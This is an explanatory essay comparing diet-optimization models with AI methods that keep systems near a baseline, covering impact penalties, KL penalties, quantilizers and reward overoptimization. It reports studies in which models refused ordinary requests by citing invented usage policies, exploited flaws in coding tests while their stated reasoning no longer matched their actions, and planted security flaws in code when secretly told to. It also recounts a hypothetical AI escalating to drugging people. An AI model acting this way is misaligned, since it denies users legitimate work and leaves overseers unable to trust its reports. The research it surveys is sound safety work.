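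All these tests check whether the user authorized an action, and none measures distance from a baseline. Authorization is probably the better criterion for an office assistant. Forwarding one confidential email may be a serious mistake even though it changes little, while reorganizing an entire archive is fine if the user asked for it. However, someone must decide in advance what each request permits.

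### Does a strong penalty make an agent useless?

An agent will do nothing if its impact penalty is weighted heavily enough. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

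One proposal is for the designer to start with a high λ, the weight on the impact penalty, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this approach and didn't think it was especially safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting in between. If a powerful AI does anything noticeable, people will talk about it, and this alone could have large effects on policy or on later AI.

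Their own solution is to exempt the effects people want. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth would be a very large impact. So the designers build two AIs, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and one the vertical. Each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each AI calculates that supplying its correct coordinate would have hardly any impact. Both supply their coordinates, and the laser hits. This stops working if either AI can see that the other is on, and few tasks can be split this way.

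Another option is to limit how much usefulness the agent may give up. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that prioritizes the task and reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance. If the allowed loss is 10 percent, the agent picks the least disruptive plan that achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible result. This keeps the agent useful, but if every plan that meets the limit is harmful, it will carry out a harmful one.

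Experiments on language models support both the objection and the reply. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained models with penalties for specific bad actions, such as deleting files destructively. When they used a penalty without a task reward, success fell to zero in every run. A small model trained with both made 0.66 violations per attempt on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on the task reward alone, and it took about three times as many productive actions. Success rates were similar, at about 10 and 12 percent, but too low to show much about how far the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. These penalties also cover only actions that the designers thought to list.

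Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to the original idea. They adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several reviewers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each decision, the program adjusts the weight on the penalty:

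new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Here harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, the target is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a safe one.

Researchers tested an impact penalty on 300 real software problems. A model wrote three solutions to each problem, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The baseline for the penalty was the solution that took the least effort.

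| | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The program kept close to its targets, but the added safety reduced the agent's performance. With a 5 percent target, the agent solved only slightly more problems than the baseline did. Part of the reason may be that the penalty counts any difference in scores, so a solution that the reviewers rate much safer than the baseline is penalized as much as one they rate much less safe. The trade-off was far smaller in a text adventure game, where a 15 percent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty.

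Adjusting the weight automatically answers part of Armstrong and Levinstein's objection, since nobody has to guess the right value. But the program finds that value by letting some harmful actions through and reacting to them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, which Armstrong and Levinstein had wanted to prevent.

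## How are AI models kept close to a reference policy?

Developers of language models limit how much training changes a model's behavior more often than they use impact penalties, which measure how much an agent changes the world. A policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, that an AI system uses to choose its actions or words. The reference policy is the existing policy that developers want the system to stay close to, typically that of the same model before the current round of training.

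The need for this became clear with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then raises the scores that the reward model gives the chatbot's answers. Because the score is only a proxy for people's preferences, a chatbot trained on it for too long starts to produce nonsense that scores well.

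### Reward minus a penalty for distance

The usual remedy has the same form as the penalty version of a diet model:

maximize average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, p₀(y) is the reference policy's probability, and β is the weight on distance. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

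KL(p, p₀) = sum over all answers y of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The divergence is measured in nats. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gives half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the reference gives that answer once in a million times, the divergence is about 13.8 nats.

The best policy has a simple formula. Let R(y) be the reward for answer y. Adding a little probability to that answer changes the objective at the rate

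R(y) − β × (ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1)

At the optimum this rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise it would pay to move probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. So ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals R(y)/β plus a constant, and

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same proof with a Lagrange multiplier. For a model with three possible answers, the formula works out as follows:

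| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 95% |

Under a KL penalty, an answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward. This protects less than it seems to, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The policy can still stop giving answers that the reference gives, whereas the logarithms in the old US food plan kept a food from falling to zero.

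β, the weight on the KL penalty, is as hard to choose as the weight in a diet model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert explains that the first project to use RLHF on such models set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. A controller raised β by up to 2 percent per step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Most developers now use a small fixed β or omit the penalty.

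### Sampling from the best of the reference

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to stay near a reference, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks everything the reference policy might do by proxy score. It keeps the best-scoring behaviors that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, then picks one at random, weighted by how often the reference would choose it. With q = 0.1, this is the same as drawing at random from the best-scoring 10 percent of the reference's choices.

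Let D(a) be the reference's probability of behavior a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means dividing by q to make the rest add up to 1, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every behavior a

If h(a) is the harm that a causes, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × h(a) / q = (1/q) × the reference's expected harm

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times as harmful as its reference on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody knows which behaviors are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can get a higher expected proxy score.

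The guarantee is weaker when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the reference policy takes each one 1 percent of the time, so it takes all three once in a million attempts. If those steps score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately will take all three every time. If it chooses among complete plans instead, the disaster happens at most once in 10,000 attempts, but ranking complete plans is much harder.

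Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple control tasks with faulty proxies. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the learner that maximized the proxy.

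Simple imitation of the demonstrations was harder to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from only a sample of human behavior and copied it imperfectly, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

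### A one-in-a-million action

If the reference policy takes a harmful action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10,000 (0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001), even if that action has the highest proxy score.

For a KL penalty, the size of the reward matters as well. Let β = 1, and suppose the harmful action scores 10 points more than the alternatives, which all score the same. The formula multiplies its probability by exp(10), or about 22,026, before rescaling:

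p = 0.000001 × 22,026 / (0.000001 × 22,026 + 0.999999) ≈ 0.022

The model takes the action about 2 percent of the time, more than 200 times the quantilizer's limit. A larger error in the reward makes the gap much wider:

| Reward advantage of the harmful action | Probability with a KL penalty, β = 1 | Highest probability with a quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
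| 15 | 77% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so an absurdly high score has no more effect than a slightly higher one. The KL divergence is also small when the problem first appears. When the policy takes the action 2.2 percent of the time, it is only 0.19 nats from the reference, because it behaves almost normally the rest of the time.

A KL penalty can offer the same kind of guarantee if rewards have a limited range. If every reward lies between 0 and M, then Z is at least 1, so no action can become more than exp(M/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Setting β to at least M/4.6 limits the increase to a factor of 100, as with q = 0.01.

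The comparison assumes that the high score is a mistake. If the one-in-a-million action really is excellent, the KL penalty gives better results, because the quantilizer will almost never choose that action.

### How far is too far?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the real quality of answers changes as a model moves away from its reference. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models.

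The score from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It has a safeguard much like a quantilizer's, since an answer can win only if it is among the n candidates, and so becomes at most n times as likely. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to values of n up to 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to 60,000, which is about 10 nats from the reference.

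Random error in the proxy produces the kind of Goodhart effect that explained Dantzig's vinegar. Under simple assumptions about that error, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. The gold score fell instead, so something else was also going wrong.

At any given distance from the reference, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle closer to the reference, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is still evidence that distance matters, but it suggests that a developer could limit distance just as well by ending training sooner.

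*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It found that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Past a certain KL divergence, only more data improves performance, and each tenfold increase in data raises that limit by only a fixed amount.

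These experiments assume that the gold model is a fair substitute for people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it was not. Liu and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the policies trained on their scores also scored very well with the gold judge. But the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. One small model that did this won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the usual judge. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because they hadn't found that adding one improved performance.

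### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

In the one-in-a-million example, the danger grew with the size of the error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially with their size. They proved that, with such errors, some policies can reach any average proxy reward while staying as close to the reference as the designer likes, and still be no more useful than the reference.

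To see how, suppose a policy follows the reference except that it gives answers scoring above some threshold t with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average reward. The KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if the reference's chance is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if the reference's chance is exp(−t) (light tail) |
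|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less distance as the errors get more extreme, so no fixed β prevents it. With a light tail, the gain always requires a distance of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that an answer's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value and the true value has no maximum.

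A quantilizer would keep its limit on harm even with heavy-tailed errors, but it might not be very useful. Kwa and colleagues considered a related agent that picks at random among outcomes scoring above a very high threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed enough, nearly all of those outcomes score that high because of error, and their average true value is no better than the reference policy's.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. A search for texts that the larger model scored too highly also found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 percent of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its reference and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are reassuring about those two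 models, but they don't show that future rewards will be light-tailed or that errors are unrelated to true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

### When the reference is only an imitation

All these methods assume that the reference is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot's reference is usually a model that imitates people, and an imitator gives some probability to things people would never do. If the imitator takes an action once in a thousand times that people never take, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from human behavior.

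In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out much, especially not simple patterns of behavior. An agent could therefore wait for something unprecedented to happen and then switch to a simple strategy that earns a very high reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, the KL divergence added by the switch is bounded regardless of how long the agent keeps up the new behavior. More training data hardly increases this divergence, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

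The researchers tested part of the argument by having Mixtral, an open language model, play a student in a written conversation. A policy built on the same model played the teacher and earned a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. The original Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the researchers capped the teacher's KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

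The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, another silence was a likely continuation, so it added almost nothing. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the one with the 10-nat cap 85 percent of the time, and over the one with the 20-nat cap 89 percent.

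A divergence of ten nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. In longer conversations with the same cap on total divergence, the divergence per word was smaller, but silence was at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

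The experiment is modest, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophic failure. But the result shows that a model can behave very differently from humans while its measured distance from the reference policy stays small.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the people the imitator learned from. If three models put an action at 2 percent, 0.1 percent and zero, an ordinary average might give it 0.7 percent, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

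### Similar actions, different results

A KL penalty usually compares what two policies do in the same situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy puts too much weight on saving money. Giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps the pump close to its reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action.

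They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. If a policy always takes the one-in-a-million action, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the χ² divergence is almost a million. Their penalty uses the square root of the χ² divergence, which is about 1,000 in this case.

This allows a guarantee. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. Measuring gains over the reference in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

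gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. They show that penalties on actions alone can't offer such a guarantee in general.

In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better:

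| | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst results in every simulation, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations it gave essentially no improvement over the reference policy. The new penalty's advantage was less uniform than it appears in the table. In the traffic simulation, a χ² penalty on states alone scored only −2.18, well below the ordinary KL penalty's score. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best weight for each method, as in the gridworld tests of impact penalties.

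For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions. The distinction should matter more for agents that use tools over many steps. In the chatbot setting, the true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty.

### Why many developers dropped the penalty

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, and many developers now train them without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training recipe, removed it because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model to exploit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that the penalty may be unnecessary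 when a program can check the answers.

Some developers drop the penalty for more practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without it because the model and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used. According to Lambert, the Chinese model GLM-5 was trained without the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe in their agent, TMax, but also lowered its reward, so they left it out.

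Other developers still penalize a model for moving away from the reference policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that training on mathematics often works better with a weak penalty or none. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, found that models trained without the penalty became less varied in their behavior, and that their scores on recorded tasks predicted their success on live tasks less well.

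Even without the penalty, most training methods limit how far the model can move from the recent version of itself that produced the latest practice answers. This keeps each step small but allows any total distance over a long run. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in experiments with rewards only at the end of a task, removing a KL penalty towards the recent version made errors increase during training. Lambert says that drift from this recent version is now the main source of failures in agents that work over twenty or more turns.

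### Forgetting and cheating

Keeping a model close to its original policy also helps preserve its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original policy.

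The KL divergence, measured only on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels required the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that divergence matters more than the training method.

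However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and lost performance. The correlation was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

The evidence that keeping a model close to a reference policy prevents cheating is weaker still. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, for better or worse. The penalty contains no information about which answers are correct. In one comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models learned to exploit flaws in a coding test both with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the models' written reasoning no longer matched what they did.

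*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where the penalty did harm. Without a strong penalty, training had made the model cheat less than it did before. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty kept the model close to its original mixture of honest and dishonest solutions, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise produce. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead proposes steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly.

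## Which lessons carry over from diets to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Several methods for keeping an AI system near a baseline have counterparts in diet modelling. Some of these pairs share the same mathematics, while others are only loosely alike:

| Diets | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Observed diet | Reference policy | Mathematical: each is the zero point for distance |
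| Observed diet | Inaction baseline | Loose: one is a record, the other a prediction |
| Distance objective | KL penalty | Mathematical: both weigh a goal against distance |
| Distance objective | Impact penalty | Mathematical in form, but an impact penalty measures changes to the world |
| Percentile bounds | Quantilizer | Loose: both depend on how common something is |
| Mixtures of real diets | Imitation of people | Mathematical for copying one person at random, loose for a trained model |

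These pairings come from comparing the formulas, not from published work. Published comparisons of diets and AI mostly concern Dantzig's attempt to follow a diet planned by a computer.

A percentile bound can exclude the very options a quantilizer would choose from. A cap on beans at the 95th percentile excludes amounts that only the top 5 percent of people eat. If the proxy were bean intake, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would choose only from those people's diets.

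A closer match is a cap set at a multiple of current intake. Let D(a) be the reference's probability of behavior a and u(a) its proxy score, and consider this linear program:

maximize the sum of p(a) × u(a)

subject to p(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every behavior a, with all the p(a) adding up to 1

The solution raises the best-scoring behaviors to their caps, one after another, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. With q = 0.5, the probability of any behavior can at most double, like the amount of any food in the Swedish school lunch model.

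Caps of either kind can allow rare combinations when they apply to one item at a time. If lentil and herring intakes are unrelated, only one person in 400 is in the top 5 percent for both, yet separate caps allow both amounts on the same day. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can likewise put together a sequence that the reference would almost never produce.

Mixtures of real diets also have an exact AI equivalent. A system could pick person k with probability wₖ and copy that person for a whole task. It would always do what some real person did, whereas someone on a mixed diet might eat half a vegan's food and half a steak lover's on the same day. But in practice, imitators are neural networks trained on many people at once, and they give some probability to actions that nobody would take, while a mixture of diets contains only foods that someone in the group eats.

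### Does the distance formula decide the outcome?

In the German comparison, the choice of formula determined whether the fluoride came from dry tea or coffee. The choice matters at least as much in AI, where the χ² divergence imposes a far larger penalty than the KL divergence for making a rare action common.

The χ² divergence is closely related to a diet formula:

χ² = sum over all actions of p₀ × ((p − p₀)/p₀)²

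This is squared relative distance, except that each change is weighted by how often the reference takes the action. It therefore heavily penalizes making a rare thing common, which is what kept Danish legumes at one gram. That penalty is a fault when it limits lentils, but it is useful when the rare thing is a dangerous action. The general lesson carries over, but a formula that works well in one field may work poorly in the other.

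A diet modeller could also borrow from AI. The table shows how much two changes from the Danish comparison would add to the distance under each of three formulas. For amounts of food, the KL formula is x ln(x/o) − x + o, where the last two terms allow for changes in the total.

| Formula | Legumes from 1 g to 40 g | Beef and lamb from 51 g to 5 g | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative | 1,521 | 0.81 | about 1,900 |
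| χ² | 1,521 | 41 | 37 |
| KL | 109 | 34 | 3 |

Under squared relative distance, eating a daily helping of legumes counts as about 1,900 times as large a change as giving up nearly all beef and lamb. Under the KL version, it counts as three times as large. That seems more reasonable, but someone would still have to ask Danes whether they agree.

### Does a penalty matter when constraints are strict?

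The US food plan suggests that a distance formula has little influence when constraints are strict, because a budget that barely covers an adequate diet leaves almost nothing to choose. The later German model shows that this depends on the constraints. Schäfer and colleagues ran it with different objectives but the same nutrient goals and the same limits on foods:

| What the model minimized | Average change per food group | Cut in emissions | Food groups below 1 g (of 24) |
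|---|---|---|---|
| Disease burden | 2,053% | 59% | 8 |
| Environmental impact | 2,525% | 87% | 13 |
| Distance from the observed diet | 23% | 19% | 1 |
| All three (35%, 35% and 30%) | 44% | 66% | 4 |

Limits on foods alone did very little to keep the diet familiar. Adding distance from the current diet to the objective reduced the average change from thousands of percent to 44 percent and preserved about three-quarters of the largest possible cut in emissions.

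The limits were loose because, in the earlier version of the model, Schäfer and colleagues set the cap for each detailed food group using only people who ate that food. Suppose one person in a hundred eats a certain fish, averaging 100 grams a day, and the cap is the 95th percentile among those people, 200 grams. The population average is 1 gram, so the model can raise it to 200 without breaking the limit.

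A chatbot has few hard limits on what it can write, so a penalty can change its output a lot. An agent may have much less choice. Some methods let an agent give up a small share of its performance to reduce side effects. If that share is 1 percent and only one plan comes within 1 percent of the best result, the agent will follow that plan however its designers measure side effects. The US food plan's one-cent budget had the same effect.

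Designers can find out whether a penalty matters by running the optimizer without it. AI researchers seem to run this test more often than diet modellers do, and it has led some of them to drop the KL penalty.

### Choosing the baseline

A modeller who starts from what poor people eat can end up recommending foods they eat only because they can't afford better ones. AI developers make a similar judgment about which existing behavior to start from when they choose a reference policy. A model that stays close to human writing keeps people's prejudices along with their good sense, and in one experiment a strong KL penalty preserved a model's tendency to cheat.

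But the reasons for staying close to the baseline differ between diets and AI. People have a right to decide what they eat, so a government needs a good reason to move them far from their current diet, even if the new one is healthier. Nobody has a comparable right to keep a language model's behavior the same. Developers keep a model near its reference for practical reasons, mainly that they have tested the reference and know roughly what it does. If they find a better reference, they can switch to it.

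An inaction baseline is closer to the diet case in this respect, because it protects things that belong to other people. But it also preserves the problems those people already have, so an agent that avoids all side effects in a badly run hospital will not improve how the hospital is run.

### Checking whether people accept the result

The combined German diet shows why closeness needs checking. Its average change of 44 percent sounds moderate, but all meat fell from 114 grams a day to 4. The average covers 255 food groups, so the few that contain meat hardly affect it. When Schäfer and colleagues measured environmental impact by land use alone, the average change was still 44 percent. But plain drinking water fell from a liter a day to 12 grams, while coffee and tea rose from about 750 grams to 1,400. Removing a food group adds at most 100 percent to the total before averaging, even if the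 food is water.

Baungaard and colleagues recommend that modellers use social and behavioral research to define acceptability, justify their limits, and compare the results with real trends or test them with people. The same advice applies to AI. A small KL divergence doesn't mean people would approve of what a model does, since even the teacher that learned to say nothing stayed within its limit.

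AI developers can collect thousands of ratings in the time a school takes to serve one menu, so checking is easier for them in that respect. However, people may approve of an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Students can usually tell whether a lunch tastes good by eating it, but someone reading a computer program may miss a security flaw. Ratings are also unlikely to catch very rare behavior. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 will miss it about 99 percent of the time.

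### Is it safer to stop at a target?

Many diet models find the smallest change that meets a target, while AI training usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty. The first approach may be safer when the reward contains errors. This is an inference from the formulas, and researchers would need to test it.

Suppose a model's reference takes a harmful action once in a million times, and the reward wrongly scores that action above all the others, which score the same. One developer maximizes reward with a KL penalty of β = 1. Another looks for the smallest KL divergence that raises the average reward by 0.1 points. The second model has to take the harmful action often enough to supply the 0.1 points, so its probability is 0.1 divided by the size of the error:

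| Error in the reward | Harmful action, maximizing with a penalty | Harmful action, stopping at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.015% | 2% |
| 10 points | 2.2% | 1% |
| 15 points | 77% | 0.67% |
| 20 points | 99.8% | 0.5% |

A larger error makes the harmful action much more common with the penalty but less common with a target. Each harmful action then contributes more towards the target of 0.1 points, so the model with the target can stop sooner. If harmless answers could also raise the reward, that model would need the harmful action even less.

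For any one reward, a developer could choose β to give the same result as the target, since the problem is convex. But a target has the advantage of not requiring the developer to know the size of the error beforehand. Even so, taking the action half a percent of the time is far too often if the result would be a real disaster, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it only 0.01 percent of the time.

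The first row of the table shows the main danger of targets. When the error is small, the penalty almost eliminates the harmful action, but the target forces the model to take it 2 percent of the time because there is no other way to reach 0.1. A coding agent that must make every test pass could face a similar problem when it can't fix the program. It may find a way to cheat, whereas a diet model that can't meet its target reports that no solution exists or allows a shortfall with a penalty.

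Targets are also less simple for an agent that is uncertain about the world. A diet model treats the iron content of spinach as exact, so it stops when the total reaches the requirement. An agent trying to make sure it meets its target can always check again, or gather more resources in case something goes wrong, so the designer would have to specify what level of confidence is enough. Many tasks also have no obvious target. People know roughly how much iron they need, but a developer can't say how helpful a chatbot has to be before it should stop improving.

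### Capping bran and getting molasses

When Dantzig capped bran, his model replaced it with molasses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of result the nearest unblocked strategy. Designers forbid a bad solution, and the optimizer moves to a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that the new solution may be just as dangerous. The banned behavior probably scored highly on the AI's reward, and very similar behavior is likely to as well.

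Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, doesn't mention diets. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. When they ban all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for it. Each ban appears to work until the AI can do something new. Eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers to edit, and it considers altering people's brains directly.

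Only one step in Dantzig's story closely fits this pattern. Bouillon replaced vinegar because it had the next highest score among the foods nobody had limited, not because the two are alike. Still, both cases arise because a designer who tries to reach an acceptable solution by banning bad ones has to exclude every bad solution that scores higher than the best acceptable one. A cap on a whole food group helps because it excludes many solutions at once.

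Arbital gives three conditions that make the problem likely to recur:

- The system searches for whatever best achieves its goal.
- There are too many possible solutions for the designers to be sure they have covered all the similar ones.
- The designers can't define exactly what they want.

In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, someone who bans the center square can check all the others and see that none works the same way. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so a chess program doesn't need endless corrections.

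Diets meet the first and third conditions but only partly meet the second. Dantzig had about 500 foods and could have capped every one in an afternoon. After that, no single food could have appeared in an absurd quantity, although combinations could still have been strange. This is why patching works tolerably well in diet modelling, where it is also common. Schäfer and colleagues report that most other countries' guideline teams that used optimization, including those in France and Australia, added settings to their models step by step instead of comparing alternatives systematically.

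In the happiness example, the AI's options keep growing as it becomes more capable, so the designers can't finish prohibiting the bad ones. Arbital concludes that an AI should work within categories of action that people have approved, instead of doing anything they haven't prohibited. Similarly, Balintfy's diet program could choose only dishes with an existing recipe, which excluded a pound of dry beans without anyone having to think of it. In both fields, a list of approved options also excludes good ones that nobody has tried.

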